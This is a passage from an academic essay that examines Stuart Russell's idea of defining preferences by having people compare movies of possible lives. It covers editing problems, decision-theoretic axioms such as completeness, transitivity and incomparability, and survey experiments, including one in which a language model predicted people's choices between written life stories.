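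Whether Velleman or Dorsey is right may not matter for Russell's purposes, because his definition depends on which life the viewer prefers, not which is better for her. But it matters a great deal to anyone making the movies. On either view, an editor can't tell how much a scene contributes to a life from that scene alone.

### Editing eighty years

Russell writes on page 236 that the viewer would experience the two movies "in a compressed form". An eight-hour movie of an eighty-year life would have about one second for each day. Nobody could follow that, so an editor would have to select scenes.

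One method that seems fair is to choose 480 days at random and show a minute of each. Long stretches of a life would then take up more of the movie than short ones, which would suit someone who judges a life by adding up its moments. But any particular day, such as a wedding, would have less than a 2 percent chance of being included. If Harriet's life were mostly dull with one magnificent day, the movie would almost certainly leave out the day she cares about most. A movie of highlights would show that day but leave out the years of drudgery that might deter someone else from choosing that life. To choose between these methods, the editor must already know whether Harriet judges a life by the sum of its moments or by the best ones.

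Running time raises the same problem. If one life lasts forty years and the other eighty, two movies of equal length hide the difference. Making the second movie twice as long shows the difference, but the viewer may neglect the extra hours or just get tired of them.

The editor also has to decide where the movie ends. Rozin and Stellar (2009), in *Posthumous events affect rated quality and happiness of lives*, had 68 students rate short life stories from 0 to 100. In one, Alex discovers a drug for a painful disease and enjoys the world's praise until he dies at 75. The students gave his life an average of 86.0 for how good it was. The average fell to 57.9 in a version where people find out after his death that the drug causes serious birth defects. The rating for José, a political activist who dies in prison, rose from 24.6 to 46.1 when the story added that his country later honoured him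 as a hero. An uneventful life with a steady job, two children and a lot of fly-fishing got 68.1, so Alex's life was rated above it only when his story stopped at his death.

That change in the ratings could be reasonable, because people care about how their work affects others, and Russell wants the movies to include whatever people care about, even events after their death. But the students also changed their estimates of how much happiness each life contained. Their estimate for Alex fell from 84.8 to 71.7, although nothing discovered after his death could have made him less happy. Including the birth defects in the movie therefore gives the viewer a fact she should consider, but probably also distorts her picture of how Alex's life felt to him.

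Leaving nothing out would spare the editor most of these decisions, but a complete movie in chronological order would still end with old age and death. Rozin and Stellar point out that the best part of a life usually comes well before the end, so the viewer would have to judge the life straight after watching its worst years. Reminding her how long the good years lasted might help, since Kahneman and colleagues think people neglect duration because they don't attend to it, not because they can't use it. A plain reminder would correct the mistake people made in the cold-water experiment. But repeatedly telling her the length of every period could lead her to add up years when what she cares about is how the story turned out.

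The two marriages are the hardest to edit. The quarrels and the happy years look the same in both lives. If the editor shortens the quarrels because they are repetitive, the rescued marriage seems never to have been in much trouble. If he keeps them but cuts the dull evenings on which the couple slowly learned to get along, their later happiness looks like luck.

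## From single choices between lives to a consistent ranking

Watching two movies shows only which of those two lives a person prefers, however well the movies are edited. Leila, who is 18 and plays the clarinet, might become a professional musician, a teacher or an office clerk, and each of these careers could go in many ways. A machine that advised her would need to know how her preferences among all these lives fit together. Russell's claim that adults have roughly consistent preferences over future lives also depends on how their choices fit together, because a single choice can't be inconsistent.

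### Putting lives in order

A person's preferences between pairs of lives form a ranking if they are complete and transitive. They are *complete* if, for any lives A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A. (If both hold, the person is indifferent between A and B.) They are *transitive* if A ≽ B and B ≽ C always imply A ≽ C.

The same two conditions make it possible to put numbers on lives. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains, a person's preferences over a finite set of lives are complete and transitive if and only if one can give each life a number u, its utility, such that

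u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A ≽ B.

One way to find suitable numbers is to give each life one point for every life in the set that it is at least as good as, including itself. If Leila prefers music to teaching, teaching to clerical work, and music to clerical work, music scores 3, teaching 2 and clerical work 1. A preferred life scores higher because it gets every point that the less preferred life gets and at least one more. The method fails if her preferences are circular, as they would be if she instead preferred clerical work to music. Each life would then be at least as good as itself and one other, so all three would score 2 even though she prefers one life in every pair.

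Comparing every pair of n lives takes n(n − 1)/2 choices, which is 3 for 3 lives but 190 for 20. If each movie lasted eight hours and Leila watched both movies for every pair, 20 lives would take her 3,040 hours. She could save time by assuming that her preferences are transitive. If she prefers music to teaching and teaching to clerical work, she can then skip the comparison between music and clerical work. A good sorting method can rank 20 lives in at most 62 comparisons, but the other 128 results would be inferred, and nobody would find out if Leila would have chosen differently. Testing whether her preferences are consistent requires showing her all 190 pairs.

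### What lotteries add

Leila's scores of 3, 2 and 1 record only the order of the lives, and 300, 2 and 1 would record it equally well. So even 190 verdicts can't show whether she slightly prefers music to teaching or would be miserable as a teacher.

This matters as soon as she has to take a risk, because averaging numbers that only show an order is as meaningless as adding them was for Harriet's sequences of pleasure. A coin toss between lives with utilities of 2 and 4 has an average utility of 3, and one between lives with utilities of 0 and 5 has an average of 2.5. Replacing the 5 with a 10 keeps all four lives in the same order but raises the second average to 5, so the second toss now has the higher average.

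In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern solved this problem by asking about lotteries, an idea the philosopher Frank Ramsey had in 1926. Suppose clerical work has a utility of 0 and music has a utility of 1. Leila can choose between teaching for certain and a ticket that gives her some chance of the musician's life and otherwise the clerk's. If she is indifferent when the chance of music is 3/4, teaching has a utility of 0.75. Someone who finds teaching barely better than clerical work might be indifferent at 1/10, even though both people would make the same choices between all three pairs of movies.

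Russell tried something similar on his graduate students. On page 23 of *Human Compatible*, he asks what odds of winning a billion dollars would make them give up a guaranteed ten million. They said about 50 percent. They therefore valued ten million dollars about halfway between nothing and a billion, though it is only a hundredth of a billion.

The ends of the scale are arbitrary. Leila could score clerical work 1 and music 5, and teaching would then score 4. Her numbers don't measure how good any of the lives is in absolute terms, and nobody can compare them with another person's. Leila's scale might run from torment to a dream come true, while a classmate's identical numbers might run from bad to slightly less bad. A machine that had to balance the two people against each other would need more information.

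Von Neumann and Morgenstern also had to assume more about the person. In addition to completeness and transitivity, their theorem requires two conditions:

- *Continuity*: if A ≽ B ≽ C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Independence*: if A ≽ B, then a lottery between A and some third option C is at least as good as the same lottery with B in place of A.

A person whose preferences meet all four conditions ranks lotteries by their expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each outcome is.

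Continuity looks doubtful for terrible lives. Leila may feel that no chance of a life in a human battery farm, however small, would be worth taking for a slightly better career. But this feeling may not match how she would actually choose. People say they would never risk death for $10, and then cross a busy street to pick up a $10 bill.

Many people make choices that violate independence. The French economist Maurice Allais described such choices in 1953. In one version of his problem, people choose between $2,400 for certain and a gamble with a 33 percent chance of $2,500, a 66 percent chance of $2,400 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Many take the certain $2,400. Removing a 66 percent chance of $2,400 from both options leaves a choice between a 34 percent chance of $2,400 and a 33 percent chance of $2,500. Many of the same people now choose the chance of $2,500. Independence rules out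 this switch, because the part removed was common to both options.

A complete movie might explain the switch. Someone who turns down a certain $2,400 and gets nothing will probably regret it for years, whereas someone who loses a gamble that was always likely to fail may hardly think about it. The movies would show these as two different lives, so the choices need not violate independence. But if every disappointment counts as a new outcome, a defender of independence can explain away almost any choice.

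### When neither life is better

Russell's two permitted answers take completeness for granted. An example from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz puts this in doubt. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, the example is a choice between two successful careers, one as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Suppose Leila watches movies of both lives and prefers neither. The law firm then raises the salary by $1,000 a year. She certainly prefers the law career with the rise to the same career without it. If she had been indifferent between law and music, she should now prefer law to music, since

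law with the rise ≻ law, and law ∼ music, together imply law with the rise ≻ music.

But an extra $1,000 a year makes no difference to her choice between law and music. So she wasn't indifferent between them before, though she preferred neither. The same reasoning applied to the convent and the circus. Chang (2002) calls it the small-improvement argument in *The Possibility of Parity*.

Perhaps Leila does prefer one of the careers, or is exactly indifferent, but can't tell. Chang replies with a choice between a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea. A person who has tasted both may judge that neither tastes better to her, and that a slightly more fragrant tea still wouldn't taste better than the coffee. She is the authority on what tastes better to her, so it is hard to see what she could be missing. The philosopher Jeff McMahan pointed out that her memory of the coffee's taste may have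 faded by the time she tastes the tea. Chang therefore suggests comparing two dresses that hang side by side. Nobody can put two lives side by side, so not knowing her own preference remains a more serious possibility for Leila than for someone choosing a dress.

Chang also gives a version of this argument that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement about a particular pair. The law career would be better than the music career if it paid enough, and worse if it paid badly enough. Suppose that a single dollar can never turn the worse of two such different careers into the better one. Then at some salary in between, law must be neither better nor worse than music. The two careers can't be equally good at that salary, because then law would be worse with 50 cents less and better with 50 cents more, so a single dollar would turn it from the worse career into the better one.

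Raz concludes that such careers are incomparable. He also thinks some relationships depend on a refusal to compare. If someone offered Leila a large sum to leave her husband for a month, she would probably be indignant. Raz's explanation is that only people who regard companionship and money as incomparable are capable of companionship. He rejects the explanation that companionship is worth more than money, because it would make it unreasonable for anyone to take the money. On his view, a viewer who refuses to rank a movie with the money against a movie with her husband may be describing her attitude accurately, and pressing her for an answer could change it.

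Chang accepts that neither career is better and that they aren't equally good, but she thinks they are still comparable. Her example is Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative than the other, and a small improvement in one wouldn't change that. She then imagines a line of sculptors starting with Michelangelo, each slightly worse than the last, and ending with a hopeless one called Talentlessi. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable. Chang argues that one slight change can't make a comparison impossible. She applies this to each sculptor in turn, back up the line, and concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too. She says that they are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

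(In the sense used so far, things on a par count as incomparable too. Chang reserves the word for things that stand in no positive relation at all.)

In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) objects that Chang's argument exploits the vagueness of "comparable". Similar reasoning would show that a man who has lost all his hair isn't bald, because plucking out one hair never makes a man bald. Chang expected this objection, but Elson argues that her reply covers only one of the two ways vagueness could undermine the argument.

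Vagueness might also explain the original puzzle without any new relation. In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, Broome asks which colours are redder than a certain reddish orange. Pure red is redder and bluish purple isn't, but there are borderline cases between them. There are several reasonable ways to make "redder" precise, and they put the boundary in different places. Broome thinks "better" works like this. On some ways of making it precise, music is better than law for Leila, and on others law is better. Raising the pay in one career by $1,000 changes the ranking on only a few of them, so neither career becomes definitely better. A much larger rise would make that career better on all of them.

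Broome's view fits the gradual way these choices change. As the salary rises, law seems to come closer to being better than music. If the two careers were definitely incomparable over a range of salaries, it would be harder to explain why law seems closer to being better at the top of the range than at the bottom.

Both philosophers mainly discuss which option is better, whereas Russell needs to know which one a person prefers. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz connects the two questions by counting two lives as on a par if it is reasonable to prefer either. Leila could then prefer music outright while her equally reasonable sister preferred law, and Russell's two answers would be enough for both. But they wouldn't be enough if Leila had no preference. If Raz is right about her, the viewer needs a third answer, "neither". If Broome's view also applies to "prefer", there may be no fact about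 which of Russell's answers is correct.

Forcing Leila to pick a movie wouldn't show whether she had a preference, since she might pick music only because she had to pick one. Economists who identify preference with choice would still count her pick as a preference. On their view completeness follows automatically, because a person faced with options has to do something.

### Verdicts that go in a circle

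Russell gives the example of a person who prefers plain pizza to pineapple, sausage to plain, and pineapple to sausage. These preferences violate transitivity. Russell says that AI can do nothing to help with the inconsistent part of someone's preferences.

The usual argument that such preferences are irrational is the money pump. Suppose the pizza eater has a pineapple pizza and will pay a dollar to swap any pizza for one he likes better. He pays to swap it for plain, then sausage, then pineapple. He now has the pizza he started with and is three dollars poorer, although he preferred each new pizza to the one he gave up.

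The main reply is that a diner who sees what is coming will refuse the first swap. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, answer that foresight doesn't always protect him. Suppose he has a plain pizza and knows that he will get up to three offers:

1. He can pay a dollar to keep the plain pizza and hear no more offers.
2. If he refuses, he can swap it for pineapple, and the offers end.
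3. If he refuses again, he can swap it for sausage or keep it.

He works backwards from the third offer, where he would take the sausage because he prefers it to plain. So at the second offer he would be choosing between pineapple and sausage, and he would take the pineapple. Refusing the first offer would therefore leave him with pineapple, and he would rather pay a dollar to have plain. So he pays for the pizza he already has, though he could have kept it for free by refusing every offer.

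Earlier money pumps with foresight relied on the assumption that people would still trust their own rationality after an irrational move. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz avoid this assumption by using offers where, at every stage, the diner concludes that he should stop. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Gustafsson extends the approach to the other conditions of expected utility theory.

Money pumps are less of a threat to preferences over whole lives, because nobody can spend sixty years as a lawyer and then swap them for sixty years as a musician. Careers are easier to swap, but someone who switched every few months would not be pursuing either of them. Circular preferences would still be a problem for Leila, because she would prefer another life to whichever one a machine recommended, and so would have no best life to aim for.

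People without circular preferences can also end up worse off than they needed to be. Broome gives the example of a student of Jean-Paul Sartre in wartime France, who could stay with his mother or try to join the Free French Forces in Britain. Suppose that on Monday he could travel fairly safely, but he stays. On Tuesday only a dangerous route is left, and he goes. If staying is incomparable with both journeys, neither choice looks wrong, but he has taken the dangerous journey when he could have taken the safer one.

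Broome argues that vagueness explains this better than incomparability does. However one makes "better" precise, either the safe journey was better than staying, or staying was better than the dangerous journey. So the student must have made a mistake on one of the two days, though there may be no fact about which. This favours Broome's view if the student did make a mistake, but he might simply have changed his mind on Monday night.

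### Long dull lives and short intense ones

Some circular preferences are harder to dismiss than the pizza eater's. The philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin describe cases where each in a series of small changes looks like an improvement, but the final result looks worse than the starting point.

Imagine 20 lives, with happiness measured on a scale where 0 is neutral. Life 1 lasts 80 years at a happiness of 100. Each later life is three times as long as the one before it and five points less happy. Life 2 lasts 240 years at 95, and many people would prefer it to life 1. They might also prefer life 3 to life 2, and so on up to life 20, which lasts about 93 billion years at a happiness of 5, barely above neutral. Anyone who prefers the longer life at all 19 steps must, if their preferences are transitive, prefer life 20 to life 1, but many people would much rather have life 1.

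Temkin takes cases like this as a reason to doubt transitivity, because different features may matter in different comparisons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three cars. Speed might matter most when comparing A with B, safety when comparing B with C, and beauty when comparing A with C, so the three verdicts may not form a consistent ranking. In the series of lives, length could matter most between neighbours and happiness between life 1 and life 20. Broome replies that the value of a fully described option shouldn't depend on what one compares it with. That is a strong reply if the viewer is judging which life is better, but a preference can still shift with the comparison, even when the viewer sees the lives in full.

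Someone who wants to keep transitivity can deny that every step is an improvement. Perhaps lives 11 and 12 are on a par, which breaks the chain. For the chain to stay broken, though, no amount of extra time at life 12's level of happiness can make life 12 better than life 11. This is unusual, since a big enough pay rise can normally make one of two careers on a par better than the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chang admits that this is unusual but thinks that series like this one may be exceptions.

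The mistake could also be in the choice between lives 1 and 20. The students in the cold-water experiment gave duration little weight even when it was a matter of seconds, and nobody can imagine 93 billion years. Length is the most obvious difference between two neighbouring lives, so people are more likely to consider it when comparing them. A movie can't correct the error, because it would have to leave out almost all of life 20.

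No human life lasts 93 billion years, but smaller circles of preferences could arise in ordinary lives. Suppose Leila becomes a lawyer, working 40 hours a week, and is offered 20 promotions in a row, each with $2,000 more a year and one more hour of work a week. She might think every promotion worth taking and still prefer her first job to the last one, which takes 60 hours a week.

### Keeping the gaps

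If Leila really has no preference between law and music, one option is to represent her preferences with the gap left in. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a theory that parallels von Neumann and Morgenstern's but doesn't assume that people can compare every pair. (One of its theorems was false as stated, and Aumann (1964) published a correction showing which extra assumptions would make it true.)

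A single utility function can agree with every preference Leila has, but it will also rank law against music, which she doesn't. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, use a set of utility functions instead. A person finds A at least as good as B if and only if every function in the set gives A at least as high an expected utility as B. Suppose two functions represent Leila's preferences, one with more weight on music and the other with more weight on security:

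| Life | Utility with more weight on music | Utility with more weight on security |
|---|---|---|
| Clarinettist | 10 | 5 |
| Lawyer | 6 | 8 |
| Lawyer with a $1,000 rise | 7 | 9 |
| Clerk | 2 | 4 |

Both functions rank the lawyer's life with the pay rise above the same life without it, and both rank the clerk's life last. They disagree about whether law or music is better, with or without the rise, so Leila has no preference between the two. A machine could safely steer her away from clerical work and get her the rise if she chose law, but it would have to leave the choice between law and music to her.

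The set of functions also gives an answer to a puzzle that the philosopher Caspar Hare raised about gambles. Suppose one ticket gives Leila law with a small bonus if a coin lands heads and music with a small bonus if it lands tails. Another ticket gives her music on heads and law on tails, with no bonus. However the coin lands, she has no preference between the lives the two tickets would give her. But if each bonus is worth one point, the ticket with the bonuses averages 9 against 8 on one function and 7.5 against 6.5 on the other, so she should take it. Philosophers still disagree about whether this answer is right.

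This approach assumes that, apart from the gaps, Leila's preferences are transitive and meet the conditions on lotteries. It can't represent a circle in which she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, because if every function ranks A above B and B above C, every function also ranks A above C.

It also makes the edges of the gaps implausibly sharp. If every extra $1,000 adds one point on both functions, a rise of $3,999 leaves Leila with no preference between law and music, and one more dollar makes her prefer law. Chang denied that such a small change could make a pair comparable, though she allowed exceptions where people compare things by a strict rule. Her example is a rule that one state of affairs is better than another only if at least one of two people is better off in it and neither is worse off. Leila's preferences follow a similar rule, since she has no preference between two options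 when her two functions rank them in opposite orders. Broome could treat the functions as different ways of making "prefer" precise, but the edges would still be sharp unless it was also vague which functions belonged in the set.

### Treating verdicts as partly random

The other repair keeps a single utility for every life and allows the viewer's answers to vary. In the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, the probability that a person chooses A over B depends only on the difference between their utilities:

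P(A over B) = 1/(1 + e^−(u_A − u_B))

If the utilities are equal, the person chooses each life half the time. With a gap of 1, the person chooses the life with higher utility about 73 percent of the time. This rises to about 88 percent with a gap of 2 and about 95 percent with a gap of 3. AI developers use the same formula to train models on people's comparisons.

On this model, someone's choices can form a circle by chance even if their utilities never change. Suppose music, teaching and clerical work have utilities of 2, 1 and 0 for Leila. If she judges each of the three pairs once, her choices will form a circle about 13 percent of the time. If the three lives were equally good, the figure would be 25 percent. A single circle is therefore weak evidence that someone's preferences are circular. The same circle recurring when the choices are repeated would be much stronger evidence, because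 the model implies that someone who usually chooses A over B and B over C will choose A over C even more reliably.

People can choose reliably because a comparison is easy, even if little depends on it. This makes it hard to use the model to measure strength of preference without lotteries, since the model infers a larger gap in utility from more reliable choices. Suppose Leila picks law with the $1,000 rise over law without it 99 times out of 100. The model turns this into a gap of about 4.6, compared with a gap of about 1 for someone who chooses music over teaching 73 percent of the time. Hardly anyone would conclude that the $1,000 matters more than the choice of career.

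The small-improvement argument is also a problem for this model. If Leila chooses law and music about half the time each, their utilities must be the same. Adding the rise then puts law 4.6 points ahead of music as well, so she should choose it over music 99 percent of the time. If Raz and Chang are right about such cases, she will still choose each about half the time. The model can't represent a gap in her preferences, because it assumes that every life has a place on one scale and that only her answers are uncertain.

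Researchers could test for this difference by asking Leila about law and music many times, preferably when she has forgotten her earlier answers, then adding the rise to law and asking again. If she now nearly always chooses law, she was probably close to indifferent before. If the rise hardly affects her answers, a set of utility functions would describe her preferences better than a single one. Neither repair would work if her choices kept forming the same cycle.

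## Experiments in which people choose between written lives

Researchers can't show people movies of their possible lives, but they can describe two lives in a few paragraphs, ask people which they would prefer, and ask again some weeks later. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment that comes closest to Russell's test. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, they gave thousands of Americans pairs of life stories and asked, "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" They then asked large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, the same question.

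### Two lives in a few paragraphs

A research assistant wrote 28 template stories, half about women and half about men. Each story covers a person's work, family, friends, hobbies and death in three to five paragraphs. In a sample story, Mia Cassopolis grows up in Knoxville, Tennessee, loses her mother at age four and spends her life touring with her brothers in a folk band. She collects cowboy boots, never marries or has children, and dies of meningitis.

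The templates leave blanks for income, age at death and year of birth, which a computer fills in at random. Mia might die at any age from 60 to 90, and her income might be between two thirds and four thirds of a realistic figure for her job. Some versions add a sentence about hardship at work or about good health. If readers choose Mia's life more often when she dies at 85 than when she dies at 65, the extra years are the likely reason, because the stories are otherwise the same on average.

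In the spring of 2025, 3,746 people completed the first survey. Abdel Haq and colleagues kept 3,050 of them, mostly dropping people who had spent less than 30 seconds on at least one pair. Each person made six choices. About four weeks later, 2,162 of them made six more, bringing the total to 31,272. One pair in the second survey repeated a pair the person had seen in the first.

The typical respondent spent 2.2 minutes on a pair, or about a minute on each life, which is very far from a virtual experience. The lives also belong to strangers who are already dead, whereas Russell asks about futures the viewer might have. A 40-year-old accountant can't become a folk singer who grew up in Knoxville in the 1940s, so she has to decide, without guidance from the question, how much of herself to imagine taking into Mia's life. The life sounds miserable if she keeps her own dislike of long bus journeys,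 but it might sound wonderful if she takes on Mia's love of music.

In other respects the stories are quite similar to the movies. They cover whole lives and tell the reader how things turned out, so readers don't have to gamble or judge any risks. By contrast, economists usually estimate how much money people would give up for a longer life from the extra pay in dangerous jobs, which requires workers to judge tiny risks of death.

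In *Living Large or Long*, Chandra (2025) registered the plan for the survey before it began. The survey was designed to estimate how much income people would trade for extra years of life, how this varies from person to person, and whether their choices reflect stable preferences. In one test of stability, the researchers added or removed a sentence about spending money for some readers, to see whether this changed how much income mattered to them. The results would help show how much an editor can influence a verdict by choosing which details to include. Abdel Haq and colleagues list the companion paper as an unpublished manuscript, so its results are not yet available.

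### The same pair four weeks later

When people saw the same pair again, 74 percent chose the same life as before. People who answered at random would have done so half the time.

Abdel Haq and colleagues report this as a test-retest correlation of 0.489. Because readers chose each story about equally often, the correlation is about equal to the share of people who repeated their choice (0.745) minus the share who switched (0.255).

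To interpret the figure, they assume that each person truly prefers one of the two lives but answers at random a fraction e of the time. Both answers then follow the person's preference with probability (1 − e)². Otherwise at least one answer is random, so the two are as likely to differ as to match, and these cases cancel out in the correlation. This gives

(1 − e)² = 0.489, so e ≈ 0.30.

On this model, people answer at random about 30 percent of the time. Half of those random answers match their preference, so they choose the life they prefer 85 percent of the time overall. As a check, the chance that they give the same answer twice is 0.85² + 0.15², or about 74 percent.

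But the same figure fits a person who has no settled preference. Suppose that whenever the accountant reads about Mia and a married schoolteacher, there is an 85 percent chance that Mia's life appeals to her more at that moment. She has only this tendency, so she isn't misreporting a preference when she chooses the schoolteacher. She will also repeat her choice 74 percent of the time. Asking her more times wouldn't reveal whether she has a settled preference, because in either case she would have an 85 percent chance of choosing Mia each time.

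It would help to know why people switch. If the cause is careless reading, reading carefully should make them much more consistent, whereas someone with only a tendency would still switch.

A third description also fits. People might have completely firm preferences about 49 percent of the pairs and choose at random between the rest. Leila could be like this if she always preferred music to clerical work but had no preference between music and law. Repeating the question could distinguish this case from the other two, but once is not enough:

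| What the person is like | Same answer both times | Same answer ten times in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Steady preference, 30 percent random answers | 74% | 20% |
| Only a tendency to choose one life 85 percent of the time | 74% | 20% |
| Firm preferences about 49 percent of pairs, random choices between the rest | 74% | 49% |

The difficulty is that anyone who read the same two stories ten times would remember what she had answered before.

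People may also switch because the stories leave so much out. Mia's story omits how she felt about never marrying. In March the accountant might imagine that Mia was lonely, and in April that she was happily independent. The accountant might then choose differently even though her own preferences hadn't changed. Russell could reasonably say that a full movie would prevent this, so the switching is weak evidence against stable preferences over complete lives. It is a more serious problem for a machine that has only summaries, because about a quarter of the choices it recorded would be different a month later.

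The same people rated some general attitudes from 0 to 10 in both surveys. The test-retest correlations ranged from 0.62, for willingness to give something up now for a greater benefit later, to 0.84, for willingness to take risks. For the importance of a long life, the correlation was 0.79. These figures aren't directly comparable with 0.489, because a rating can shift by a point while a choice between two stories can only stay the same or flip. Still, people's broad attitudes seem to have been fairly steady over the month, and some of the switching may come from difficulty applying them to two particular lives.

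### Which life comes first

Abdel Haq and colleagues also found that the order of the stories had a statistically significant effect on people's choices, but they don't report how large the effect was or whether it favoured the first story or the second. They randomised the order, so the effect shouldn't distort their averages. It could still decide an individual choice, especially between two lives that the reader finds about equally attractive.

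A tendency to choose whichever story came first may also have made people look more consistent than they were. Under Chandra's registered plan, the repeated pair would be identical in every randomised detail, presumably including the order. If so, someone with this tendency would give the same answer twice even if they didn't care about either life. A better test would reverse the order the second time.

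This order effect has a different cause from the one in Clara's movies, because nobody's values change much in the minute it takes to read about Mia. Anyone who could screen the movies would therefore have to consider ordinary habits of reading and choosing, as well as how watching them changes the viewer's values.

### Other people's choices, and a language model's

Two people who saw the same pair of lives made the same choice 61 percent of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.217. Some of the disagreement comes from random answers. Under the model, dividing 0.217 by 0.489 removes this effect and gives 0.444, so two people's true preferences would match about 72 percent of the time.

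Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that, on average, 80 percent of people truly prefer one life in a pair and 20 percent prefer the other. A machine that gave everyone the more popular life would choose wrongly for about one person in five. Russell's definition is meant to protect those people, since it is based on what each person prefers. But Abdel Haq and colleagues assume that everyone has a true preference. If many readers only tend to choose one life over the other, some of the 20 percent may have no settled preference for the less popular life.

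GPT-5.4, a language model from OpenAI, predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. It matched people's answers 66 percent of the time when it answered directly and 68 percent when it reasoned first. One cause is that the model is much more consistent than people. When researchers repeated a pair, it gave the same answer at least nine times in ten.

Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that, random answers aside, the model also picked the life that most people prefer in 86 percent of pairs when answering directly and 92 percent when reasoning. Its scores for matching people's answers were close to the best this strategy allows. Even a judge who always picked the majority's preference would match people's answers only about 71 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.15). This is because, on average, 80 percent of people share that preference and choose accordingly 85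 percent of the time, while the other 20 percent choose that life by accident 15 percent of the time.

To do better, the model would need information about how each person differs from the rest. The researchers gave it each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children, then added the person's answers to the eight questions about attitudes. This changed the model's choices but didn't make them meaningfully more accurate. The model had learned a good deal about what Americans in general want from life, but it couldn't use these details to predict what an individual wants.

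A model that predicts people's choices well can also reproduce their mistakes. Abdel Haq and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet be certain whether the model recovers preferences or copies biases that look like preferences. If readers give too little weight to how long a life lasts, for example, a model that predicts their choices perfectly will do the same. When GPT-5.4 reasoned before answering, it predicted choices slightly better, but the value it assigned to longer life, relative to income, was more than twice the value people did. A model can therefore predict which life someone will choose without correctly estimating how much each part of that life matters to them.

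### Do the choices go in circles?

The experiment with life stories can't show whether anyone's preferences are circular, because nobody saw the same story in two pairs within a survey. For example, someone who preferred Mia to the schoolteacher never compared both of them with the same third person.

Hammitt and Tunçel (2023), in *Monetary values of increasing life expectancy*, asked people to choose between each pair of three options, though the options were much simpler than lives. They offered about 1,050 Americans three programmes that would lengthen life by the same average amount, between about one and four weeks. The first reduced the risk of dying during a single decade only. The second reduced the yearly risk by a constant amount at every later age, and the third by a constant percentage, which helps most in old age, when the risk is highest. People could also say they were indifferent.

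Three questions with three possible answers each allow 27 patterns of answers, 14 of which are intransitive. Someone answering at random would therefore give an intransitive pattern 52 percent of the time, but only 12 percent of the respondents gave one. Careless answering is very unlikely to have produced such a low figure, because Hammitt and Tunçel arranged the questions so that anyone who always picked the first programme, or always the second, would give an intransitive pattern. In two earlier studies of similar choices that they review, between 10 and 15 percent of respondents gave intransitive patterns.

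Even the 12 percent may not have had circular preferences, since choices can form a circle by chance, as Leila's could in the Bradley-Terry model. If people with consistent rankings chose the option they prefer 85 percent of the time, like the readers of the life stories, about 13 percent of them would give circular answers (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.15 + 0.15 × 0.15 × 0.85). This suggests that chance could explain nearly all the circular answers, though the comparison is rough because the 85 percent comes from a different experiment, in which nobody could answer "indifferent".

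This result gives some support to Russell's claim that adults have roughly consistent preferences, but the test was easy because the programmes differed only in when they reduced the risk of death. Whole lives differ in many ways, and researchers would need to show people every pair from a set of three or more complete stories to find out how often their choices form circles.

### The life people choose and the life they expect to enjoy

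People who choose Mia's life might think she was happier, or they might admire her devotion to music. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, separated these reasons by asking people both what they would choose and what would make them happier. Their 2,699 respondents were patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, Cornell students, or members of a national telephone sample. One question offered a choice between a job with reasonable hours that paid $80,000 and allowed 7.5 hours of sleep a night, and a job with unusual hours that paid $140,000 and allowed six.

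Across all the questions, people chose the option they expected to make them happier 83 percent of the time. Most of the mismatches went in the same direction, whereas carelessness would tend to produce about equal numbers in both. Among the Denver patients, 12 percent chose the higher salary although they expected to be happier with more sleep, and 1 percent did the opposite. Among the Cornell students, the figures were 23 percent and 1 percent. Whenever one option offered more money, people favoured it more in their choices than in their predictions of happiness.

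The gap was widest for some of the decisions that mattered most to the students. Given a choice between following a passion and pursuing a practical career, 35 percent chose the career despite expecting the passion to make them happier. Given a choice between an apple and an orange, only 5 percent chose the fruit they expected to make them less happy. These figures leave out students who expected no difference in happiness.

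Benjamin and colleagues found that happiness was still the best single predictor of what the students chose. Sense of purpose, control over one's life, the family's happiness and social status also helped to explain their choices. Only 7 percent of the students said that any mismatch between their answers was a mistake, though 23 percent thought they might regret one. Like Nora, who preferred the future in which she nursed her brother, the students seem to have wanted some things more than their own happiness.

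However, some choices in the survey may not be preferences. The researchers also asked some people which option they would *want* themselves to choose, and in 28 percent of cases this differed from what they said they would choose. Someone might expect to take the $140,000 job but wish she were the kind of person who would take the other one, much as Owen wished he were more devoted to the concert hall. She could give either answer to Russell's question about which life she prefers.

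The results also depended on how the researchers asked the questions. When the same people answered both questions, the share who chose an option and the share who expected it to make them happier differed by an average of 10.8 percentage points. When different people answered each question, the average difference was 7.4 points. Seeing the two questions together may have encouraged people to treat them as different. Order also affected which reasons seemed important. When the students rated the options on a list of considerations, their ratings on the considerations near the beginning of the list were more closely related to what they chose.

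In a pilot study, Benjamin and colleagues asked students a question about something close to a whole life: whether they would rather be born in 1950 or 1990, and which would make them happier. Most answered 1990 to both. Among those whose two answers differed, more chose 1990 but expected to be happier if born in 1950 than the reverse.

All of these people were guessing how happy they would be. A viewer who had watched movies of both jobs would know how happy each made them, and might discover that six hours of sleep was enough. The gap between what people choose and what would make them happiest could then shrink, but the survey is good evidence that it wouldn't disappear, because many of the students' other reasons, such as their families' happiness, would still apply.

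### Years in poverty for years of life

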